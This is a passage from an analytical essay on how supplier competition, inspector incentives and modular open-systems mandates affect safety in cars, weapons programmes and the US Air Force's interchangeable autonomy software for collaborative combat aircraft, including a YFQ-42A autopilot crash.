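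An example with invented figures shows why the pattern matters for safety. Suppose an outsourced system has 20 faults per 1,000 cars in its first year and one fewer each year after that, while an in-house system starts at 26 and has three fewer each year. The outsourced system has fewer faults for the first three years, the two are equal in the fourth, and the in-house system has fewer from the fifth. After seven years, each has accumulated 119 faults per 1,000 cars. If the buyer had instead replaced the outsourced system with a similar new one every three years, the total would have been 134. Frequent replacement reduces total faults only if each new system starts with substantially fewer faults than its predecessor started with.

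Carmakers may choose to outsource the systems in which suppliers are already ahead, which could account for some of the early advantage. Novak and Stern also found that the pattern varied with the carmaker's existing skills and with how much there was to learn during the model's life.

Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010), in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, studied a single carmaker. They mapped which of the vehicle's subsystems depended on each other and which engineers had worked together. According to Reliable Plant, a trade website, the researchers could not survey the engineers because many had moved on since the design work, and the company refused access to email and phone records as too intrusive. They reconstructed the communication from engineering change orders, the records of each change to a part.

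Gokpinar and colleagues recorded a "coordination deficit" where a subsystem's technical connections exceeded the communication among its engineers. They then tested whether subsystems with larger deficits had more warranty repairs, controlling for earlier warranty repairs, the number of parts and engineers, the share of new parts, and the number and quality of design changes.

Subsystems with larger deficits had more warranty incidents. In the analysis of 2006 models, with 3,159 observations, the average subsystem had 4.54 incidents on the study's scale, and each extra unit of deficit was associated with 2.44 more. The largest deficit, however, was only 0.291, and a typical difference between subsystems (one standard deviation) was 0.068. That typical difference corresponded to about 0.17 more incidents, or 3.7 per cent of the average, with a margin of error from about 1 to 6 per cent. The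 difference between the smallest and largest deficits corresponded to about 16 per cent.

Other factors were more strongly associated with incidents than coordination deficits were. A typical difference in the share of new parts went with about 11 per cent more incidents, and a typical difference in the share of problematic design changes with about 15 per cent more. This comparison may understate the importance of coordination, because the researchers controlled for earlier warranty figures, which a deficit lasting years would already have raised.

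The subsystems with the most trouble had an intermediate number of connections to the rest of the car. Hopp's explanation was that people pay attention to the most connected systems because everyone knows they will be difficult, and simple ones need little coordination, but the intermediate ones get overlooked. An integrator that concentrates its checks on the boundary between mission autonomy and autopilot might likewise miss a more routine connection, such as the one that passes fuel weight to both.

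Hopp estimated that poor communication caused about 20 per cent of design problems. Managers had told the researchers that design accounted for 40 per cent of quality problems and manufacturing for the rest, so poor communication would explain about 8 per cent of all quality problems in these cars.

The study covered one company's own development process, so these gaps arose without any vendor boundary. *In-house Globalization* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2011) extended the work to design teams spread across a carmaker's own sites. Hopp told Reliable Plant that delays in design tasks became more likely as more sites worked on a subsystem, particularly a highly connected one, and advised cutting four sites to three or three to two where possible. These findings suggest that what matters is whether the right engineers talk to each other. That is harder across separate companies when they guard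 secrets or when the buyer restricts contact, as the US Army did in its helicopter software demonstration. Deficits between companies might therefore be larger than any in the first study, and its estimates do not show what effect those would have.

Physical distance also affects quality. *Supply Chain Proximity and Product Quality* (Bray, Serpa and Colak, 2019) used four sets of car data to link the defect rates of 27,807 components to the locations of 529 component factories and 275 assembly plants. A tenfold increase in the distance between the component factory and the assembly plant raised a component's expected defect rate by 3.9 per cent, so moving a supplier from 100 kilometres away to 10,000 would raise its defect rate by about 8 per cent.

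Quality also improved more slowly in the more scattered supply chains. Distance harmed quality more in early generations of a model, in components with complex configurations and with suppliers that spent little on research. All three conditions apply to a young autonomy industry with small entrants, although software developers can inspect each other's code remotely if their firms allow it.

Each of these effects on quality is fairly modest. If competition does reduce a module's faults by a fifth, that would outweigh the extra defects from distance or from a typical coordination deficit. But the studies count all defects equally, whether a rattling door panel or a failed brake sensor. Misunderstandings about how two modules interact might cause many of the accidents even if they cause few of the defects.

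### When the inspectors compete

Buyers who cannot judge safety themselves often rely on inspectors, who can also compete for customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

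Suppose, for illustration, that a returning customer is worth $60 in future profit and that illegally passing a dirty car carries an expected penalty of $5. If the garage has few rivals, perhaps one in twenty customers whose cars fail will leave for good. An honest failure then costs the garage $3 on average, which is less than the penalty for cheating. With a dozen rivals nearby, two in five might leave, so an honest failure costs $24 and the garage makes more money by cheating. Regulation limited what garages could charge, which left leniency as one of the few ways to attract customers.

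Bennett and colleagues observed existing garages, so busy areas with many garages might differ in ways they could not fully measure. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, which deals with that problem. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. The researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

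Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, the experiment does not show which change had the largest effect.

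Competition affects makers and inspectors differently because their customers want different things. A maker's customers want a good product, but a maker that hires an inspector wants its product to pass, so competition rewards the inspectors most willing to pass it.

This can also undermine competition between the makers. Suppose 50 of 100 modules on the market are safe. Strict inspectors pass all 50 and mistakenly pass 5 of the unsafe ones, so a certified module has a 91 per cent chance of being safe. Lenient inspectors pass the 50 safe modules and 35 unsafe ones, which lowers that chance to 59 per cent. A buyer who relies on the certificate then does little better than one who chooses at random. A firm that spent heavily on safety gets the same certificate as one that did not, but must justify a higher price. Firms then under-invest in safety, as Baumann and Friehe's model predicts when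 safety is unobservable.

Competition between inspectors does less harm if the buyer or a regulator chooses them, pays them and rechecks a sample of their results. Rival inspectors could even be useful under those terms, because the buyer could send the same module to two of them and compare the reports. An air force can already do this, but a car buyer would need a regulator to do it.

### From engines and warranties to autonomy software

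The F-16 engine competition began with engine stalls. Pilots knew when an engine had stalled, so the Air Force could count the stalls and tell both firms what it wanted. Autonomy software can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a drone that picks a poor route in rain may still arrive, and nobody records a fault. To get the benefits of the engine competition, a buyer of autonomy software would first have to define the dangerous behaviours and collect data on how often each product shows them.

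The Air Force also already knew the F100 well when it brought in a rival engine. Bolkcom noted that the F100 had accumulated two million hours of service by 1984. If 150 uncrewed jets each flew for two hours every day, they would need about 18 years to reach that total, and their software would change many times in that period. Engines change too, but the firms in the engine war relied on small modifications to proven designs, so most of the earlier experience still applied. Much less of it may apply when a learned model is replaced.

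Warranty data have a different weakness because they capture only faults that owners notice and ask someone to fix. A car that detects pedestrians slightly late at dusk will produce no claims until it hits somebody. Novak and Stern's results may also differ for software, because a supplier can send a correction to every vehicle overnight. These updates could close the gap in later improvement if the contract pays for corrections, but they could equally spread a new fault to the whole fleet.

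The evidence on communication should carry over better, because software engineers also need to know what their colleagues assumed. The evidence on inspectors probably carries over best, because an assessor who fears losing an autonomy vendor has much the same reason to be lenient as a garage that fears losing a customer. The assessor's leniency would also be harder to detect, since a judgement about a neural network is harder to repeat than a smoke measurement.

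## Government audits and surveys of open-systems mandates

An air force can choose and pay its own assessors, but they can judge only what a supplier lets them see. Congress has tried to secure some access by requiring military buyers to specify the interfaces between modules. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017 required a modular open systems approach (MOSA) for major programmes that entered development after 1 January 2019. Under the current thresholds, a major programme is one expected to cost more than $525 million to develop or $3.065 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. The act for fiscal 2021 extended the requirement to all other defence programmes. All programmes must use MOSA "to the maximum extent practicable", and an official who approves a major programme without it must state in writing that it is not practicable.

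Under the statute, as printed in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a programme's interface is acceptable if it follows a widely supported standard or if the supplier delivers a machine-readable definition with documents that explain what each data field does. The second option addresses the kind of ambiguity that made the driverless car in the earlier example brake too late. But a supplier could meet the requirement by describing a field as "time of report" without stating whether that time is measured at the camera or at the module's output.

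Congress also gave the government the right, for a negotiated price, to share data about these interfaces with other firms, even if the supplier paid for all the development. Programme offices need detailed regulations to use such rights in contracts. The Pentagon began writing them in 2012 and, according to GAO, was still drafting them in October 2024. Industry groups objected that an earlier draft would have given the government more data than it needed.

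### Twenty programmes

From June 2023 to January 2025, GAO examined how programmes had responded. It chose nine major programmes covered by the 2017 act, leaving out highly classified ones and those in litigation. It added 11 faster-track programmes, which are meant to produce a prototype or start delivering equipment within five years, taking up to three of the newest from each service. The sample therefore represents recent programmes, where the law should have had the most effect, rather than all the Pentagon's weapons.

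Fourteen of the 20 programmes told GAO that they used MOSA to some extent: five of the nine major programmes and nine of the 11 faster ones. The 14 included all six Army programmes. GAO did not check whether the designs complied, so these figures are self-reported.

Programmes described as using open systems had very different designs. The Army made the quality of each bidder's open design a factor in choosing the winner for its Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a tilt-rotor. Its planners had calculated that the Army could not afford its intended fleet unless upkeep became cheaper. The Army's new helicopter engine was meant more narrowly to fit aircraft from different makers without proprietary interfaces, including those of the engine's control software. GAO counted a new radar for the B-52 bomber among the six non-users, although its displays had open interfaces.

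None of the 20 programmes GAO reviewed could provide a formal analysis of MOSA's costs and benefits. Pentagon officials gave GAO two such analyses when asked. A consultant had written one for the Army's aviation office, which said nobody had validated it, and the other came from a graduate programme.

### Reasons for refusing

Officials who decided against MOSA mostly cited cost and time. The B-52 radar programme had planned an open design until its leaders chose an existing radar to save money. Converting that radar to an open design would have cost an estimated $40 million to $60 million and required testing the modified version. Officials feared that this work would delay delivery. The programme still fell ten months behind, partly because of test failures.

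The Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike, a hypersonic missile, had an urgent deadline, and engineers had already designed its glide vehicle without open interfaces. A Space Force weather programme planned only two satellites and saw little point in making them easy to upgrade, since upgrading a satellite in orbit costs too much. Pentagon engineering officials replied that other satellites could have reused the parts.

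These reasons are plausible, but without an analysis nobody can tell whether they were good ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that opening the B-52 radar costs $50 million and makes each of five later upgrades $15 million cheaper. The programme saves $75 million on upgrades and comes out $25 million ahead. But if each new supplier's module needs $8 million more testing than an upgrade from the existing supplier would, the upgrades save only $35 million and the open design loses $15 million.

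GAO's best comparison involves two missiles derived from the same Navy weapon, which homes in on enemy radars. The Navy's longer-range version, the AARGM-ER, did not use MOSA. Programme officials said they lacked the money and could not recall whether anyone had made a business case. The Air Force's Stand-in Attack Weapon was first planned as an AARGM-ER repackaged to fit inside an F-35. Air Force leaders rejected that plan because every later upgrade would have required adapting new parts to a proprietary design. They ordered the programme to use the service's open standard for air-launched weapons, and the programme received the money to do so.

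Two programmes with nearly the same starting point made opposite choices because one programme's leaders insisted on theirs. In a few years, they could provide a rare controlled comparison of upgrade costs, integration faults and repeat testing. So far, GAO has only Air Force officials' expectation that the open missile will cost more now and less later.

Programme officials also described disadvantages. An openly published interface may help an enemy find ways to attack it, so programmes have to plan cybersecurity more carefully. In a 2023 Pentagon survey, programme managers said that adding MOSA to an existing system was expensive, because engineers had to change the design and the government had to buy rights to the interface data. These are managers' beliefs, but the B-52 estimate also suggests that adding MOSA is expensive.

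### Plans without modules

Programmes that claimed to use MOSA often did not specify in writing what it meant for them. By law, a major programme's request for proposals must list the minimum set of major components. Only four of the programmes that GAO reviewed addressed this in their requests. The Air Force's E-7A radar aircraft programme did so in detail, but the Navy's Constellation-class frigate programme described general aims such as reusability and did not identify the components in any of its three main planning documents.

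Some officials said they had recorded their decisions elsewhere, in briefing slides or engineering software. But the executives who must approve a programme's plans told GAO they had little capacity to review the MOSA details and left this to subordinates. Only two of nine offices overseeing groups of programmes had a formal process for coordinating MOSA among them. Officials at the Air Force command that buys most of its weapons had asked for money to hire MOSA specialists, but the Pentagon refused the request.

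This matters for safety because engineers cannot assign responsibility for an interface until they know which modules it joins. If the frigate's documents do not identify the modules, its builder has no agreed list of boundaries for which to record assumptions. GAO did not make this argument. Its four questions were whether programmes used MOSA, planned for it, had resources for it and received adequate policy and guidance. Officials who suggested how to measure MOSA's value mentioned competition, quicker upgrades and the cost of replacing a part compared with developing a new system. None of the measures GAO reported counted accidents, faults found during integration or hours of repeated testing.

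GAO's audit of 20 programmes is good evidence that the open-systems mandate has not yet produced consistent planning, but it provides almost no evidence about whether open systems are safer. The programmes are also too new to show whether open interfaces lead buyers to change suppliers, though some older Navy programmes can show this.

### A sonar and a ship

Officials in the Pentagon's cost office told GAO that open design had saved money on submarine combat systems. The best-known example is the sonar programme Acoustic Rapid COTS (commercial off-the-shelf) Insertion, or A-RCI. In the 1990s the US Navy was losing its lead in detecting other submarines, which had become quieter. Its sonar ran on custom military computers that were slow and expensive to improve. Beginning in the late 1990s, the Navy kept the underwater sensors but replaced the computers that processed their data with commercial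 ones. It planned to update the hardware every two years and the software every year, but later slowed the software updates to every two years.

Separating the software from the hardware let the Navy consider signal-processing methods from companies, universities and government laboratories. It compared them on recordings made at sea before choosing which to install. Holmstrom's theory favours this kind of competition, and the Navy could run it because it owned the recordings and had experts who could judge the results. The Navy reports that A-RCI cut development and support costs several times over, though these figures come from the people who ran it.

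The Navy updated its submarine sonar faster than independent testers could evaluate it. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees weapon tests and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In its annual reports of the early 2010s, it complained that the Navy generally finished testing each version after submarines had already deployed with it. By then engineers were building the next version, so the findings came too late to improve it. The office judged the sonar effective against older submarines in some conditions but not against modern ones. Late testing would be more dangerous for mission autonomy software that commands an aircraft directly than for a sonar, whose operators interpret what it displays.

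The Navy's Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, was a more ambitious use of modules. The Navy planned for each ship to carry one of three mission packages, for hunting mines, fighting small boats or hunting submarines, and for crews to swap packages within about four days. By 2012 it had found that a swap could take weeks, because equipment and specialists also had to be moved to the ship. In 2016 the Navy gave up routine swapping and assigned each ship a single mission. It moved to cancel the submarine-hunting package in 2022 and declared the mine-hunting package ready for initial use in 2023, more than 14 years after the first ship entered service.

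The main problem was that the packages themselves did not work, so designing the ship to accept any package brought little benefit. The first mine-hunting package depended on an underwater drone system that had to run for 75 hours between serious failures. In 2015 the Pentagon's test director reported that it fell far short of this and that years of work had not made it more reliable. The Navy stopped buying the drone the following year.

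A-RCI succeeded by replacing parts of a working sonar one step at a time, and the engine makers in the F-16 competition succeeded with limited changes to proven designs. The Littoral Combat Ship's builders, however, settled the interfaces and built hulls before anyone had finished the modules. Uncrewed jets are more like the ship, since the Air Force is buying airframes while their mission software is still in development.

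### What the F-35 costs its inspectors

Lockheed Martin, the F-35's main contractor, controls much of the technical information needed to maintain the jet because the Pentagon did not secure it when buying the aircraft. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, called that a serious mistake in 2023 and said it had given the contractor a lasting monopoly.

GAO reported in the same year that only about 55 per cent of the fleet could carry out at least one of its missions, far below the Pentagon's goals. More than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. The military's own depots were years behind in learning to fix them, and maintenance crews depended on the contractor because they lacked technical data and training. In 2024 GAO put the lifetime cost of operating and supporting US F-35s at $1.58 trillion, up 44 per cent from $1.1 trillion in 2018. Inflation and a longer planned service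 life account for part of the rise, so lock-in cannot explain all of it.

The effect on safety is harder to measure. A mechanic without design data may be able to replace a worn part but unable to judge how much wear is dangerous. The military then has to accept the contractor's judgement of its own product.

Independent testing of the F-35 also depended on its supplier, Lockheed Martin. Test ranges could not reproduce the dense air defences that the jet might face, so the testers needed a simulator. In 2015 the programme abandoned one that Lockheed Martin was developing and asked a Navy team to build another, which still used the company's software model of the aircraft. The team completed the 64 required trials in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, when Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 jets.

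Simulating enemy defences is difficult whoever owns the data, so lock-in was only one cause of the delay. But an error in the supplier's model could pass unnoticed into the government's tests unless flight data exposed it. MOSA would have solved only part of this problem. The rights Congress created cover the interfaces, so a buyer can connect a module to its own test equipment and observe how it responds. To find out why it responds that way, the buyer needs data on the module's internals, which it must negotiate for separately.

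### After the audit

The Pentagon accepted all 14 of GAO's recommendations, which called for a standard method of comparing MOSA's costs and benefits, better reviews of programme plans, coordination between programmes, an estimate of the staff and money needed, and clearer policy. By August 2026, GAO had closed three, each after the Pentagon or one of the services published or updated guidance. The other 11 remained open, and the Air Force and Army expected to finish several of theirs by March 2027.

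The Pentagon has decided not to pursue two of the open recommendations as GAO intended. In its February 2025 guidebook, the department told programmes to weigh the costs of a modular open systems approach (MOSA) against its benefits but gave no method for doing so. In June 2026 an official told GAO that the department was not working on a method and would concentrate on putting MOSA into its contract solicitations. The official also said the department planned to stop setting MOSA requirements in policy. Instead, its leaders would make clear that they expected every programme to use MOSA, and specialists would shape the details.

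Judging by the two missiles, pressure from leaders can work, perhaps better than a rule that exempts whatever is not practicable. But such pressure produces open designs whether or not they suit the weapon, and nobody has to estimate how much testing the designs will need.

Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes how Congress changed the law in the act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Earlier law told the services to build commercial and other widely supported standards into major interfaces as far as practicable. The new act instead requires interfaces that are adequately defined and that come with the documents another firm needs to integrate its module. This better matches what an integrator needs, since the helicopter software demonstration showed that a component can follow a standard and still misread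 its data. However, fewer shared standards could mean more interfaces that only one programme has tried.

The same act gave the Pentagon until March 2026 to build a digital system for tracking the technical data it has bought for major weapons. Where it lacks data needed for repairs, it must ask the contractor for options. Congress dropped stronger "right to repair" provisions after manufacturers objected that they could lose intellectual property. In their explanatory statement, the negotiators blamed the Pentagon's planning more than any gap in the law, which fits GAO's finding that programmes neglected MOSA early on.

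Another provision is meant to speed up the approval of alternative suppliers. Each military department must set up panels to complete certain approvals of new parts and sources within 14 days, and parts that civil aviation authorities have already reviewed will usually skip further military review. This lowers the recertification costs that protect established suppliers. The change is safe if the panels mostly reduce waiting time or reuse sound evidence, but risky if they shorten the examination itself. The civil review may also have assumed lighter use than a part gets on a combat aircraft. *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (Field, 2025) adds that certain software programmes gained access to alternative testing pathways, but no guarantee that they can use them.

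The next year's House committee draft, the *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, included a section on MOSA and technical data rights. In June 2026 the committee adopted a right-to-repair amendment that would give the Pentagon access to critical maintenance data, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) reported in September that the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text.

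Access to data helps only if the government has people to use it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader). He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and put the saving at more than $300 million a year. The cut leaves fewer people outside the services who can question a test plan or report an unwelcome result. It does not halve the amount of testing, because the services' own test agencies carry out most of the trials.

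That loss matters more as modules change more often. The test office could not keep up with a sonar that changed every two years, and the Air Force hopes to exchange mission software far more quickly than that. Automated tests that run on every new version could do some of the testing, but someone independent of both the vendor and the programme still has to decide which situations they cover.

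## Flight and sea trials with interchangeable autonomy software

The US Air Force expects to swap mission software quickly because it has defined the boundary between that software and the rest of the aircraft. It published this boundary, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), on 28 July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). Under A-GRA, the aircraft maker supplies the software that keeps the aircraft flying, and another vendor can supply the software that conducts the mission. Military trials since 2022 give some idea of how well such a division works in practice.

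### What crosses the boundary

A-GRA is a messaging standard, according to slides by Colonel David Liu and Benjamin Noble, who lead the Air Force group behind it (Liu and Noble, 2026, *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*). Some messages carry requests from the mission software to the flight software, or reports from the flight software on the state of the aircraft. Others, such as acknowledgements, authorisations and status reports, travel by radio between the drone, its operator and a crewed fighter.

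Changes can come from three parties. The mission software vendor can update its product without touching the flight software. The aircraft maker controls the flight software and is responsible for integrating both kinds of software, as Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* notes. The Air Force controls the standard and keeps revising it. A revision that changes the meaning of a message affects every vendor at once.

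Vendors can check their software with a test harness, a program that exchanges messages with the software and examines the replies. Liu and Noble list as an achievement that the harness no longer lags behind revisions to A-GRA. This suggests that vendors had sometimes been building to a standard that the tests did not yet cover. The group has also added "testable pre-conditions" to part of the standard to reduce integration problems between the mission software and whoever commands it. These seem to serve the same purpose as the assumptions in an assume-guarantee contract. As of June 2026, the high-priority goals for flight tests still included error handling and management of zones that limit where an aircraft may fly.

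Officials have made two different claims about airworthiness approval. Liu and Noble credit A-GRA with "reduced airworthiness impacts". Six weeks later, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* promised rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". The second, stronger claim holds only if the mission software cannot request anything dangerous. The flight software can refuse a turn that would overstress the wings, but many dangerous requests are well within the aircraft's limits. Suppose a drone is flying 150 metres to one side of a crewed fighter, and its mission software orders a level 3 g turn towards the fighter. Once banked, the drone accelerates sideways at about 28 m/s² and covers the 150 metres in a little over three seconds. The flight software would not refuse this turn unless it also tracked other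 aircraft.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with these drones, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his airmen treat the software much like a student pilot. They first ask whether it can stay in its space, fly and avoid other aircraft. At least two of those are safety tasks that the mission software partly handles, so updating that software can make the aircraft more dangerous even if the autopilot remains approved.

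The Universal Armament Interface, an older Air Force standard that lets an aircraft use different makers' weapons through common software, gives some idea of which costs an open interface reduces. Liu and Noble estimate that it cuts the time to fit a new weapon from 7.5 years to 1.5 and saves about $22 million. Of that saving, $19 million comes from software development, $2 million from interface documents and $1 million from laboratory time. These are the group's own figures, and they do not show how much testing remains. But they fit the economic argument that an open interface removes most of the engineering cost of changing suppliers and much less of the cost of showing that the result is safe.

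### One standard, several versions

Programmes that adopt a shared standard may still end up with incompatible versions of it. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme also uses a related standard for mission-level commands, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI). The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) defines messages and patterns of interaction but lets each programme choose how to encode and transmit them. Liu and Noble acknowledge that programmes also add their own extensions, so their systems need translators to exchange messages. Five versions could need ten two-way translators, any of which could misread a time stamp. The group plans a new release with a core set of messages that all programmes share.

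Products built to one specification can also differ in how well they meet it. Liu and Noble report results for DLOS, a communications project in which five firms ran their software against the same 14 conformance tests. Lockheed Martin passed 9, Northrop Grumman 10, and BAE Systems and L3Harris 13 each. RTX claimed all 14, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory was still checking that claim. DLOS isn't autonomy software and the products were unfinished, so the failures are weak evidence about accidents. But they show why a buyer needs a test result for each vendor instead of a general assurance that everyone follows the standard. The Air Force's announcements about A-GRA flights include no comparable figures.

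According to Mobility Engineering, the consortium that developed A-GRA also produced reference code and a software development kit for vendors of mission autonomy. If rival firms build on the same kit, a fault in it could appear in all their products, and comparing the products would not reveal it. Programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same mistakes even without sharing code.

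Liu and Noble describe a weapons version of this approach, a standard for the internal parts of munitions that requires third-party verification. They call the laboratory that does the verification necessary for safety-critical components. The same verification seems warranted for mission autonomy on aircraft that fly beside a crewed fighter.

### Three of six pairings

On 12 February 2026, days after Sidekick's first flight on the YFQ-42A, the U.S. Air Force announced that Collins and Shield AI had both started semi-autonomous flight testing, Collins with General Atomics and Shield AI with Anduril. But Anduril and Shield AI had not yet flown together when Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) covered the announcement, though Anduril said they would "very soon".

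Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* describes a 24 February test flight of Anduril's YFQ-44A. The aircraft took off and flew to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and performed a series of test tasks. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's own mission software, Lattice, which repeated the tasks before the aircraft landed.

The YFQ-44A flight tests are a good way to compare rival autonomy products, because the aircraft was the same and the conditions were probably similar. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that Hivemind completed every required test point, and Anduril reported that Lattice completed the same ones. A buyer would learn more from how close each product came to a limit, since two products can pass the same test even if one nearly failed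 it.

Switching products in flight also introduces a hazard. If the operator tells the first product to stay out of an area and it stores that order only in its own memory, the second product may plan a route through the area when it takes over. Both products would be working correctly, so the aircraft's safety would depend on the standard requiring them to store such orders where the next product can read them.

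Hivemind and Lattice on the YFQ-44A and Sidekick on the YFQ-42A are three of the six possible pairings of the three leading products with the two aircraft. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force required his company to be able to fly both aircraft in simulation, but paired it with only one for flight tests because there was no time to do both. Hivemind had by then flown on the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet from which the YFQ-42A derives. Open Arsenal, the Air Force portal that hosts A-GRA, overstates the flights described in the article by summarising it as showing that both Sidekick and Hivemind had flown on both firms' prototypes.

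Claims about speed vary in the same way. Bradley said that integrating Hivemind with a new aircraft takes weeks, while the portal's figure is hours. The portal's figure resembles a laboratory result that Taylor reported in 2025, in which engineers replaced an operator's display and controls in under five hours, a job that had once taken four months. Replacing a display and controls in a laboratory is much easier than replacing the software that decides where a jet will fly.

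### The June contracts

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft, four months early, and chose six software vendors. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists them as Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. The service also awarded production options to Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for their ability to meet "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements". These options fund the first of two six-month competitive phases, after which the service plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

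Every vendor must keep its software compliant with A-GRA, but the announcement does not mention safety evidence as a basis for the awards. The U.S. Air Force may well weigh that evidence elsewhere. If it doesn't, firms will put their effort into what the buyer measures, which is the weakness Holmstrom and Milgrom identified. In its slides *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, the Air Force also lists "tailored airworthiness" and "risk tolerant flight test" among its methods and says that "schedule is sacred".

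Testing all six pairings properly within that schedule would be difficult. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a pairing has a serious incident on fewer than one flight in 100, testers would need to fly it about 300 times without one. Six pairings would need about 1,800 flights, or about five a day for a year, and an important software update could invalidate some of the earlier results.

Each new pairing of software and aircraft would need fewer test flights if evidence from earlier pairings carried over. Flights with Sidekick also test the YFQ-42A's autopilot, and some of that evidence should apply when Lattice flies the same aircraft. But Lattice may command manoeuvres that Sidekick never did. An engineer would have to compare the two products' commands over the same range of speeds, altitudes and weights before deciding how many of the Sidekick flights count as evidence for Lattice.

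The number of aircraft and software pairings is also growing. Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A made its first fully autonomous flight in the autumn (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*), weeks after the Air Force said it wanted 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. If the Air Force also bought the YFQ-48A, it would have three aircraft types, which would make nine pairings with three software products and eighteen with all six.

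Crewed fighters add another interface. In October, Singsit (2026) reported in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that an F-22 had directed Anduril's drone in flight. General Atomics' drone has also flown alongside crewed fighters, but Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, describes these flights as demonstrations and says real teaming trials are still to come. A pairing that works with a ground console might process an order from a cockpit incorrectly, especially if the fighter uses a different version of the message standard.

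The US Navy has tried a cheaper way to explore such combinations. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's command for developing aircraft, described a test in which Hivemind flew two real target drones made by Kratos. A simulated F/A-18 fighter directed them to defend patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft. The real drones cannot collide with simulated aircraft, so testers can safely repeat a dangerous encounter hundreds of times. But a simulated fighter behaves only as its programmers expect, so the test misses some of the surprises it is supposed to find.

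### The crash of 6 April

The autopilot that failed in the YFQ-42A crash had made about 43 flights, compared with nearly 700,000 for General Atomics' standard autopilot, the company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week. But the standard autopilot suits long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard, while the new one has to allow the sharp turns of a fighter without overstressing the aircraft.

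Aviation Week describes it as an "inversion" autopilot, which uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that will produce a desired motion. The model depends on the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jet weighs 40,000 newtons (about four tonnes) and its centre of gravity is 10 centimetres further back than in the model. The model then overestimates the nose-down torque from the wings' lift by 4,000 newton-metres, and the autopilot moves the tail to compensate. If the jet's resistance to pitching is 10,000 kg·m², the nose accelerates upwards at 0.4 radians per second squared and rises about 11 degrees in the first second. The autopilot also measures the jet's actual motion and corrects for errors, but just after take-off it has little height in which to do so.

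A wrong weight could also weaken the protection against bad commands. Suppose the jet weighs 40,000 newtons and its wings can safely carry 240,000, so the autopilot should limit turns to 6 g. If the autopilot is set for a weight of 36,000 newtons, it will allow 6.7 g, which loads the wings 11 per cent beyond their limit. Mission software that requested such a turn would not be at fault, since it relies on the autopilot to block commands the aircraft cannot withstand. The Air Force's argument for quick software updates also relies on the autopilot to do this. A runtime monitor would have helped only if it had its own way of estimating weight and balance.

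The division between mission and flight software probably made the investigation easier. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the faulty autopilot was separate from the software Collins and Shield AI were writing. General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the crash together, and flights resumed after 45 days. If one learned model had handled everything from sensing to flight control, engineers would have had more trouble finding a miscalculated aircraft weight.

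However, the case was easy because General Atomics' engineers could inspect their own code without asking a rival for access. The crash also came shortly after take-off. On the February flights, the test teams switched on the mission software only once the aircraft was airborne, so if they did the same in April, it may not have been in use. A fault that appears only when Sidekick requests an unusual turn would be a much better test of whether the boundary helps investigators.

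It is also unclear whether the fault lay entirely within the autopilot. In its statement, General Atomics attributed the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation" without explaining whether the formula or its inputs were wrong. Weight changes as fuel burns, so the autopilot depends on fuel and payload figures, and even a correct formula gives a wrong answer if those figures are wrong. If the figures came from another module, the crash would be partly an interface failure.

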